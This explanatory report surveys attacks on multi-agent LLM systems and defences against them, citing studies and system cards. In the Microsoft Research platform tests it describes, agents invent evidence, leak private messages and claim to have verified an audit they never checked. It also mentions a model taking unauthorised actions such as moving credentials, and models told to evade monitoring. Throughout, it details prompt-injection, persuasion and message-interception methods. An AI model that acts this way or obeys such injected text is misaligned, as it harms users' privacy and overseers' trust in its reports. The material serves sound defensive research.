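These calculations also assume that the hostile agent can't sway the others. If its arguments lower each honest agent's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the majority is right only 65.2% of the time. Once the honest agents' accuracy drops below about 86%, the company would get more accurate answers by asking a single agent in private.

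Voting also requires several agents that can answer the same question. In the applicant example, only the database agent reads the records, so if it drops a candidate, the other two agents have nothing to compare its answer with. The company could give a second agent access to the database, but an attacker could then also target that agent. An ordinary program that counts the records would catch this particular omission with fewer resources.

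### The Byzantine bound

Counting votes is easy if everyone trusts the counter. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies groups without a trusted counter. In its example, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, and traitors among them may tell different generals different things.

With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying. Because the commander may be loyal, he has to obey the order. But the second lieutenant has to reason the same way, so a treacherous commander can get one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat.

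Lamport and colleagues extended this argument to larger groups and showed that a group can tolerate hostile members only if they make up less than a third of it. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two hostile members but not three.

The bound is stricter than requiring an honest majority. A group of five agents, two of them hostile, has an honest majority but exceeds the bound. An orchestrator that collects one vote from each agent avoids conflicting messages, but the decision then depends entirely on the orchestrator.

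The result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Honest members must also carry out the agreed procedure correctly, and someone must be able to limit how many members are faulty.

A shared model undermines the last two assumptions. If one hostile text can fool every copy of the model, the number of faulty members can jump from one to all. A model may also simply fail to follow the procedure.

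If identities are easy to create, an attacker can also exceed the limit on hostile members by registering more of them. Knowing the sender becomes less useful too, because a receiver may correctly identify three accounts without knowing that one person runs them all.

Digital signatures help with some of this. If nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a traitor can't misreport what someone else said. But signatures don't prove that accounts have different owners, and agents can still agree on a false answer. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can still supply a meaningless reading, and their method ensures only that every processor uses the same reading. Similarly, agents that all rely on the same doctored CV could all accept its false claims.

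The method also requires many messages. With seven members and up to two traitors, the version without signatures takes as many as 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages to establish what one member said, or 840 to do so for all seven.

### What agents do when asked to agree

The bound shows when a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a simple task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

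Without any hostile members, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached valid agreement in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups reached it less often. When the instructions included a warning that hostile agents might be present, the larger model's success rate was 59.1%, compared with 75.4% without the warning, even though every agent was honest in both cases.

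Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer still, mainly because groups ran out of time, and they seldom settled on a bad number. The rules contributed to the timeouts, since a run could end early only if two-thirds of all agents, including the hostile ones, voted to stop. Stalling does less harm than a wrong decision if a person can step in, but it is enough for an attacker who wants to block a decision.

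Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a similar game to test a conventional remedy. Each group had 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model. The bound would allow seven hostile members, but the groups often failed to agree with far fewer. In one set of trials, they agreed in six of ten runs with no hostile agents, three of ten with two, and two of ten with four.

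In further trials, a filter discarded the six highest and six lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest. The groups agreed every time, even though six was more than the actual number of hostile agents. This matters because a defender rarely knows that number.

Anand and Pappas acknowledge that their hostile agents pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. The filter also works only on answers that software can sort. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to written answers by having each agent rate its confidence in the messages it receives and filter them by that rating. This makes the defence more widely useful, but brings back the risk that a persuasive message will fool the model doing the rating.

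### When the hostile member can argue

*When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) measured this persuasion more directly. It put one to five honest agents in a discussion with one or two hostile agents that argued for wrong answers. All agents could see one another's responses. In the results below, the agents first answered 100 questions independently, then took turns responding to one another for two more rounds. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy the system lost between the first and third rounds.

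| Model | 1 honest, 1 hostile | 3 honest, 1 hostile | 5 honest, 1 hostile | 5 honest, 2 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 34 | 17 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | 14 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

If the agents had only voted, none would have changed its answer and these losses would be zero. The last column shows a group of seven with two hostile members, which is within the Byzantine bound, yet every model lost at least 13 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover free discussion.

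Adding honest agents generally helped groups resist a hostile member. The order of speaking also mattered, even though every agent could read all the others' answers. Groups resisted best when agents answered simultaneously, seeing only the previous round's responses. They did worst when agents spoke in turn from the start, because a hostile answer could reach some agents before they had formed their own. A company can therefore easily improve a vote by collecting the first answers privately.

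Honest agents were also harder to mislead once they reached a consensus. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to conformity, and describe a case where a misled agent returned to the majority's answer. But conformity protects a group only while the majority is right. The experiments used questions with known answers and at most five honest agents, all in the same role, so they are weaker evidence about larger teams or open-ended work.

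### Where the hostile member sits

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attacker who controls no agent but can intercept and replace the messages that one agent receives. The attacker used a language model to adjust its messages as the conversation developed. The agents ran on GPT-4o, arranged in four ways:

- a chain of three agents
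- a tree with two parents and four children
- a complete network of three agents
- a random network of four

In the chain and the tree, the last agent gave the answer. In the other two, a separate model read and judged the discussion.

These are the attack success rates in AutoGen, one of the two frameworks tested, when the attacker targeted the second agent or, in the tree, a child:

| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
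|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| An unwanted function in otherwise working code | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal to answer biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

Topology made the most difference for the biology answers. He et al. suggest that other agents notice a wrong answer more easily than an extra function in code that still works. Discussion therefore helps only if the honest members can recognise the problem.

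The attacker's success also depended on which agent it targeted. In the complete network, its success rate for wrong biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when it targeted the last speaker instead of the second. In the tree, the rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when it targeted a parent instead of a child. Less persuasive messages cut the complete network's rate to 13.6%.

The researchers also attacked two systems for writing software. MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, failed in at least 75% of attempts whichever agent they attacked. In ChatDev, which specifies the goal and output of each phase, attacks worked 45% to 69% of the time on the two agents in the coding phase and never on the two outside it.

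These results provide little evidence about large majorities because, with one target among three agents, even the complete network falls outside the Byzantine bound. The attack also breaks the assumption that messages arrive unaltered, so it would fail if receivers checked message signatures, unless the attacker also controlled the sender.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing systems of three types. They made one agent in each system produce subtle errors, either by rewriting its instructions or by altering its messages, and measured each system's performance on coding, arithmetic, translation and judging text. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

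Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which receives several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. The comparison included only two systems of each type, so some of the difference could come from their prompts or the number of agents.

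A hierarchy also offers less protection if the hostile member is near the top. In two non-hierarchical systems, corrupting the agents that assign work led to lower coding scores than corrupting the agents that do it (22.0 against 26.8 in MetaGPT). Both studies still found that chains were the weakest arrangement. An agent in a chain can stop a hostile instruction from spreading by refusing to pass it on, but the last agent has no second version of the work to compare with the one it receives.

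In one linear coding system, a faulty agent reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector to check and correct each message brought the score back to 75.0. But the inspector can rewrite everything the agents send, so an attacker who compromised it would have even more power than the attacker in the experiments by He and colleagues.

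### Manufactured agreement

Two tests on Microsoft Research's internal platform, where more than 100 agents had been interacting for weeks, show how an attacker can make it seem that many agents are speaking independently.

In the first test, the attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented evidence, claiming for example that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the thread led back to the attacker.

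Most of these 42 agents were presumably honest, so a limit on the number of hostile members would not have prevented the pile-on. Their comments all came from a single claim, so the agents were more like the four copying one source than like 42 independent witnesses.

In the second test, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same agents about an invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another agent added text from the attacker to its own system prompt. A third reported that it had verified the audit, but the logs contained no record of a check.

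The three hostile accounts were far fewer than a third of the more than 100 accounts, but the attack worked because the target agent consulted only those three. If it had picked three of 103 accounts at random, the chance of picking all three hostile ones would have been about one in 177,000. Random strangers couldn't have confirmed an audit, but the agent could have asked its owner.

Some agents refused, including one that observed that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research says that many complied but gives no rates, so the test shows that the deception can work, but not how often.

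A few agents also became more cautious without specific instructions to do so. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote the popular statement on privacy that later helped other agents refuse attacks. Some new agents picked up these norms before anyone attacked them.

The warnings spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation, and popularity is no better evidence for the warnings than for the accusation. Microsoft Research recommends that agents stop treating a claim as credible just because several peers repeat it, and that platforms check whether apparently separate accounts are independent.

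### Finding and isolating a hostile member

Many detection systems give each agent a suspicion score based on its messages, its links to other agents and its past behaviour. If the score is too high, the system can block the agent's messages, cut some of its links or remove it. SAIGuard, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues review, acts earlier by predicting how a message would change the receiving agent's state, and can stop the message before delivery.

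A monitor can detect a hostile agent only from the activity it records. A monitor beside one agent may have a detailed history of nearby agents but miss an attack that passes through several distant ones. A central monitor covers more of the network, often through less detailed logs, and whoever runs it gains access to a great deal of private information. Both depend on logs that the attacker hasn't altered.

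Covert coordination may not be visible even in complete logs. Yang and colleagues also describe research in which reports that are each true lead a group to a false belief. A detector that checks each message for lies or malicious instructions would miss both.

A group may blame the wrong agent. In one Microsoft Research test, the attacker asked one agent to help a second get settled on the platform and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions and, over five messages, collected the medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact of the second agent's user. A monitor watching only the second agent's conversations would have flagged the first agent, and removing that agent would have left the attacker free to recruit another.

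False alarms can outnumber correct ones when hostile agents are rare. Suppose one workflow in 100 contains a hostile agent, each workflow has seven agents, and a detector catches 90% of hostile agents but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Across 100 workflows, it would flag about 35 honest agents and, on average, 0.9 hostile ones. If it removed every agent it flagged, up to about a third of the workflows would lose an honest member, and any workflow with no other agent to do the removed agent's job would stop.

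If the detector removes an honest agent by mistake, the group also becomes easier to defeat. Seven agents can tolerate two hostile members, but six can tolerate only one. Reducing a suspect's influence, or asking a person before removing it, would make mistakes less harmful, though the suspect could do more damage in the meantime.

Attackers can also try to use the removal process against honest members. On Microsoft Research's platform, a low reputation score restricted an agent's access to certain tools. The false accusation could therefore have limited what its target could do as well as damaged its reputation, although Microsoft Research doesn't report whether it did.

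## Whether more capable models remove the problem

Most of the attacks described so far work only if a model makes a mistake, such as treating a line in a database as an instruction or believing three unknown participants that vouch for one another. People who favor hardening the agent expect more capable models to make fewer of these mistakes, and in most tests they do. But developers also train new models specifically to resist prompt injection, so the tests rarely show how much of the improvement comes from greater general capability.

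### How much better newer models resist

An early sign that capability helps came from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for agents that Microsoft released in 2025. According to *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), prompt injection was a serious weakness there for smaller models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Microsoft's later network test, in which six agents in a row disclosed private data, used other models, so it doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have disclosed it.

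The same researchers then tested a different kind of manipulation in a simpler market with one buyer and one seller. The seller valued its coffee beans at $4 each and the buyer valued them at $8, so any price in between benefited both. The researchers had a language model write about 30,000 odd bargaining ploys based on Wikipedia articles, then gave them to a GPT-5 buyer. When GPT-5 played both sides without the ploys, neither side lost money in 1,000 rounds. When the buyer had the ploys, a GPT-5 seller lost money in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than GPT-5 despite being a lighter model, so resistance doesn't simply follow general ability.

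System cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models, mostly show improvement too. In the table below, the June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the security vendor NeuralTrust, the August figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5 from Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI reported the results for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

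| Model | Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% success, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Injection through function calls and through connectors | Robustness scores of 0.910 and 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% success |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | An outside benchmark of indirect injection | Anthropic's most robust model to that date |
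| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's injection tests | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | All the injection tests in its card | Similar to or better than Opus 5 |

The 0.05% rate is the lowest, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the test partly measured resistance to an attacker the model had been trained against. TechRepublic reports higher success rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how they reach most agents in a workflow. The June scores are consistent with this. If they give the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven attacks made through function calls succeeded.

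Progress hasn't been steady either. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, though, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection. These findings can both be right because a model can get better at resisting some attacks while getting worse at resisting others.

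### What a low rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The GPT-5 seller lost money 0.5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and one who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance. How much this matters depends on the harm. A coffee seller can probably live with one bad deal in 200, but a company whose agent guards social security numbers may not survive one leak.

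A published success rate should specify whether it is per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the rate for single attempts, the formula gives about a 56% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, then all 200 failed in more than 99% of scenarios.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Superalign, quoting Anthropic's own tests, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries and near certainty long before 200. Evidently, attacks failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded early on others. The extra safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to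 57.1%.

In a restricted coding setting, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded. The kind of work therefore made far more difference than the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 shown in the table.

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of whether repeating a request helps extract a secret from a multi-agent system. They first put three agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. Prompt injection extracted it only once, and the other agents didn't repeat it. In a second test, an agent that delegated work to specialists received a request for a secret that one specialist held. A single request failed in all five trials, while repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five.

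Both tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the failed attacks don't show that more capable models resist. The effect of repetition is also uncertain, because a gap as wide as 0 of 5 against 3 of 5 successes would turn up about one time in six even if repetition made no difference. If the effect is real, repetition still may not have worn the agents down. With a constant 6% chance of success per request, at least one of 15 requests would succeed about 60% of the time, and five single requests would usually all fail.

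### Attackers that learn from failure

Independence fails in the other direction when the attack is adaptive, meaning the attacker revises it in response to the model or defence it faces. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios for such attacks, including reviewing code, drafting replies to support tickets and assessing a supplier. In each scenario, the attacker controls part of what the defending model reads and tries to get a specific bad output. A program checks whether the attack succeeded.

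Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles against all three models, with five contests for each scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. These are the shares of contests that attackers won:

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
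|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| All three | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Attackers won only 3 of the 945 contests (0.3%) in the first round. At that rate, they would have won about 4.7% of contests over 15 independent rounds, but they won 11.4%. Much of the difference came from the second and third rounds, which added 32 wins. The win rate was still rising at round 15, so attackers would have won more contests with a higher round limit.

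A separate experiment shows more directly that feedback made the difference. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. Sending a model a fixed list of attacks once may therefore be a poor test of how it fares against a persistent opponent.

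Memory helped defenders too. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time and 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. When the attackers also had instructions suited to a defender with memory, they won 8. This matters when an orchestrator starts a new worker agent for every task, because each worker has no memory of the attacker.

The overall rate depends on what counts as a win. Just over a quarter of the 108 wins came from the support-ticket scenario, where the attacker only had to get a referral code into a drafted reply, even a reply to its own ticket. Jain and colleagues counted 97 wins when they excluded cases where the model may have approved repaired code, and 152 when they counted every appearance of a protected text, including in refusals. The defenders had no tools and worked alone, so none of these wins involved a hand-off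 or a privileged action.

### Each model has its own weak points

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, was the easiest to attack overall. The gap between the other two could easily be due to chance. But these averages conceal opposite weaknesses, which Jain and colleagues checked in larger experiments with 60 contests per defender:

| Attacker's aim | Attacking models | Wins against Opus 4.6 | Wins against GPT-5.4 | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
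|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal an earlier user's secret | All three | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Reveal an earlier user's secret | Opus 4.6 only | 38 | 14 | 12 |
| Accept a weak paper on invented authority | All three | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Accept a weak paper on invented authority | Opus 4.6 only | 0 | 1 | 47 |

The model that was most robust on average was by far the worst at keeping the secret. In one contest, Opus declined to share the password and then included it in a technical explanation. The researchers chose these two scenarios because their first results were striking. Selecting scenarios this way would normally exaggerate a difference, but both contrasts held up in new contests.

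Changing a model's instructions can also reduce such weaknesses. The researchers added a paragraph telling defenders to trust the original material over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut attackers' wins from 110 to 70 of 270 contests. In the two scenarios that relied on invented authority, wins fell from 23 of 90 to none. Attackers still obtained the secret in 18 of 45 contests, the same number as without the paragraph. A model that follows such a rule strictly might also ignore an honest correction, and the researchers' check on ordinary tasks was too small to rule that out.

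To test whether attacks carried over between models, the researchers recorded 62 successful message sequences and replayed each one three times against every model. The sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model they originally beat, but in only 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two. More than half of those 44 successes came from replaying attacks on GPT-5.4 against Gemini. Attacks on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials.

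The 67% figure is another reason to distrust a low average rate. An attacker may need many attempts to find an attack that works, but reusing it is then much more likely to succeed, including against other companies that run the same model.

The low rate at which attacks transfer between models helps a mixed-model workflow when agents vote. Text that fools one reviewer will probably not fool the others, so their errors should be closer to independent than those of identical copies. Low transfer helps less when one agent can do the harm alone. A workflow in which Opus holds the secrets and Gemini approves the papers has both models' weaknesses.

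The software around a model also makes a large difference. In a public competition that Jain and colleagues organised in March and April 2026, participants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending systems, all running on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The attackers' success rate ranged from 5.7% against the best defence to 32.2% against the worst, a wider spread than among the three larger models. Leaving out two defences that often crashed narrowed the spread slightly, to about 24 percentage points.

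### Whether capability also helps the attacker

Attackers can use better models too. Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as an attacker, compared with 38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was much better at defending than at attacking, so the two abilities don't necessarily improve together. Jain and colleagues note that a model's refusals limit the attacks it will write. Its record as an attacker may therefore reflect what it was trained to refuse as much as its skill.

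Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning inputs against each defender as the best of them did alone, though they also had three times as many contests. A developer who tests a new model with one automated attacker is likely to miss weaknesses that another would find.

Human attackers can also try strategies that language models refuse to write. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government bodies that test AI models. Competing developers would have little reason to collaborate on this work if any of them considered the problem solved.

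Training against strong attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, helps less if the hostile member is a capable model. OpenAI is investigating results suggesting that its more capable models could be harder to oversee. Most of these results come from tests in which it told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring. Harder oversight would weaken any workflow that relies on detecting its hostile member, however well the honest members resist prompt injection.

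### More obliging and more exposed

Huang, Payne and colleagues think the odd ploys worked in their coffee market because a helpful agent tries to make sense of whatever its partner tells it. The models handled familiar pressure tactics well, often naming the tactic in their reasoning or making a counter-offer. They had no learned response to strange pretexts, so they engaged with ones a person would probably have dismissed. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't vary how helpful the models were. It also fits badly with the finding that Qwen3-4B lost money far more often than GPT-5, unless the smaller model was weaker at bargaining for other reasons.

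Recent system cards partly support the worry that newer models comply too readily. In tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, despite its good results on prompt injection. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions its users hadn't authorised, such as moving credentials, more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that OpenAI attributes this to greater persistence. Such an agent could do damage in a workflow even without a successful prompt injection.

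The trend is mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In the gpt-oss-20b competition, how well a team's defence resisted attacks was almost unrelated to how well its systems did on ordinary tasks. The typical team passed 96.6% of those tasks at the first attempt. Systems can therefore resist attacks without refusing to cooperate, at least on tasks this simple.

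Better models may also lead companies to build agents that are more exposed to attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot gives attackers more to exploit. An agent with memory, more tools and more partners reads more text that strangers can influence. If a new model is ten times harder to fool but reads ten times as much hostile text, attackers succeed as often as before. Each success does more harm if the company has given the agent wider permissions.

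## Whether securing each agent secures the whole system

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, protects a single agent through the software around its models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in tests that this protection doesn't hold when agents that each run CaMeL work together, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as a trusted request.

### How CaMeL protects one agent

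CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides an agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the tools' output. The reader processes emails, web pages and database records, but can't call tools. In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it.

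*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a simple case in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The planner writes a program that fetches the email, has the reader extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from an untrusted source.
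3. The reader returns an address. The interpreter marks this as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

A hostile line in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email. This property is called control-flow integrity, which means that a system's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. But the hostile line might still get the reader to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. That would change the data without changing the plan, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy check.

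Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests. But its protection has limits even for one agent. A plan can contain branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used fake cookie notices to lead an agent down such a branch to a malicious website, an attack they call branch steering. COBRA, a defence described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), also fixes in advance what each branch may do. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks.

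The interpreter can also lose track of where information came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL labels a variable when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret without carrying a label. CaMeL also assumes that tools do what their descriptions claim, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026). This assumption matters because malicious or altered tools caused harm more often than injected text did in the incidents that Wang and colleagues reconstructed.

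### Three protected agents and one leak

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to all three agents in the applicant system, using GPT-5.2 for every planner and reader. They planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address. Then they made the usual request for a Slack summary for Julie.

The database agent's planner wrote a program with a single query. The records came back as a stored value that the planner never saw, so the planted instruction couldn't affect the planner. The orchestrator's planner had also written its program before any records arrived. Both agents followed the same plans as in a run without the attack.

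The attack succeeded at the next hand-off. The reader's summary of the records still contained the planted instruction, and the orchestrator's program inserted that summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner treated the whole request as trusted. The planner wrote a program to send a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider.

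Each agent followed its own plan, but a stranger had written part of the messaging agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The orchestrator's interpreter had labeled the summary as coming from an untrusted source, but the request reached the messaging agent as plain text, without that label.

The researchers had set no security policies, because they wanted to test control flow separately and any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. A rule against emailing anyone outside the company would have stopped this leak. A more flexible rule that depended on where the data came from would have failed, because the messaging agent no longer had that information.

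Protecting each agent stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, because the attack has to make the database agent itself run an extra query.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem extends beyond the applicant system to other systems where the agents form a tree and each agent treats the one that calls it as its user. If such a system has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

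The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible:

- For any tool an agent has, some request will lead the agent to use it and return the result.
- For any two tools, some request will lead the agent to use the first and include its result in what it sends to the second. Other agents count as tools here, and the two tools can be the same one.

Suppose agent A has a tool that reads web pages. If A can call agent B, some request will lead A to read a page and include its text in an instruction to B. If A can't call any agent, another agent, P, must be able to call A. P can ask A for the page's text, then call A again with an instruction that includes it. In both cases, the called agent's planner receives a stranger's text as if its user had written it.

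As the second case shows, an agent at the bottom of the tree can be unsafe even though it has no other agent to pass text to, because its own output can come back to it as an instruction.

The theorem shows that at least one request makes the system vulnerable, not that every request does. It also doesn't show that an attack will succeed, because the planner might ignore the hostile text. A builder could avoid the result by making the agents less flexible. For example, an orchestrator limited to a fixed list of requests couldn't pass on a stranger's text, but it also couldn't pass on a summary for Julie.

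### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, splits each request that one agent sends to another into two parts. One is an instruction in ordinary language, which the receiving planner reads. The other is a set of named values, which the planner can use in its program without seeing their contents.

In the applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the messaging agent to send Julie the attached summary, and would pass the summary as a value. The messaging agent's planner would write a program that sends the value to Julie on Slack. If the planted instruction was still in the summary, Julie would see a strange line in her message, but no email would go to the outsider.

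The orchestrator has instructions to use the two parts correctly, but the protection doesn't rely on it following them. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction depends on something a tool returned. It also keeps each value's labels attached as the value moves between agents, so a policy about who may receive applicants' records can still apply when the messaging agent tries to send them.

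This restores control-flow integrity for the whole tree. The user's request determines the orchestrator's program, that program determines which instructions the orchestrator can send, and those instructions determine the other agents' programs. Branch steering remains possible because untrusted data can still affect which branch a program takes. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the labelling gap that Garby and colleagues found, so its current code may sometimes let through an instruction that its design forbids.

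Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't extended the proof beyond trees of agents. When agents talk as equals or write to a shared memory, it may be unclear whose instructions should count as trusted. The researchers suggest a general principle that information should never become more trusted just by moving from one agent to another.

### What the tests found

To measure how often these attacks succeed, the researchers adapted AgentDojo for multiple agents. MultiAgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. An orchestrator divides each task among two to four specialists. In the banking tasks, for example, separate agents handle payments, files and account details.

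The researchers ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and defence. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
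| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't conclude that it is immune. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and participants in the large public competition that Dziemian and colleagues drew on found successful attacks against every leading model tested. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, a success rate of up to 0.4% is statistically compatible with 949 failed attempts.

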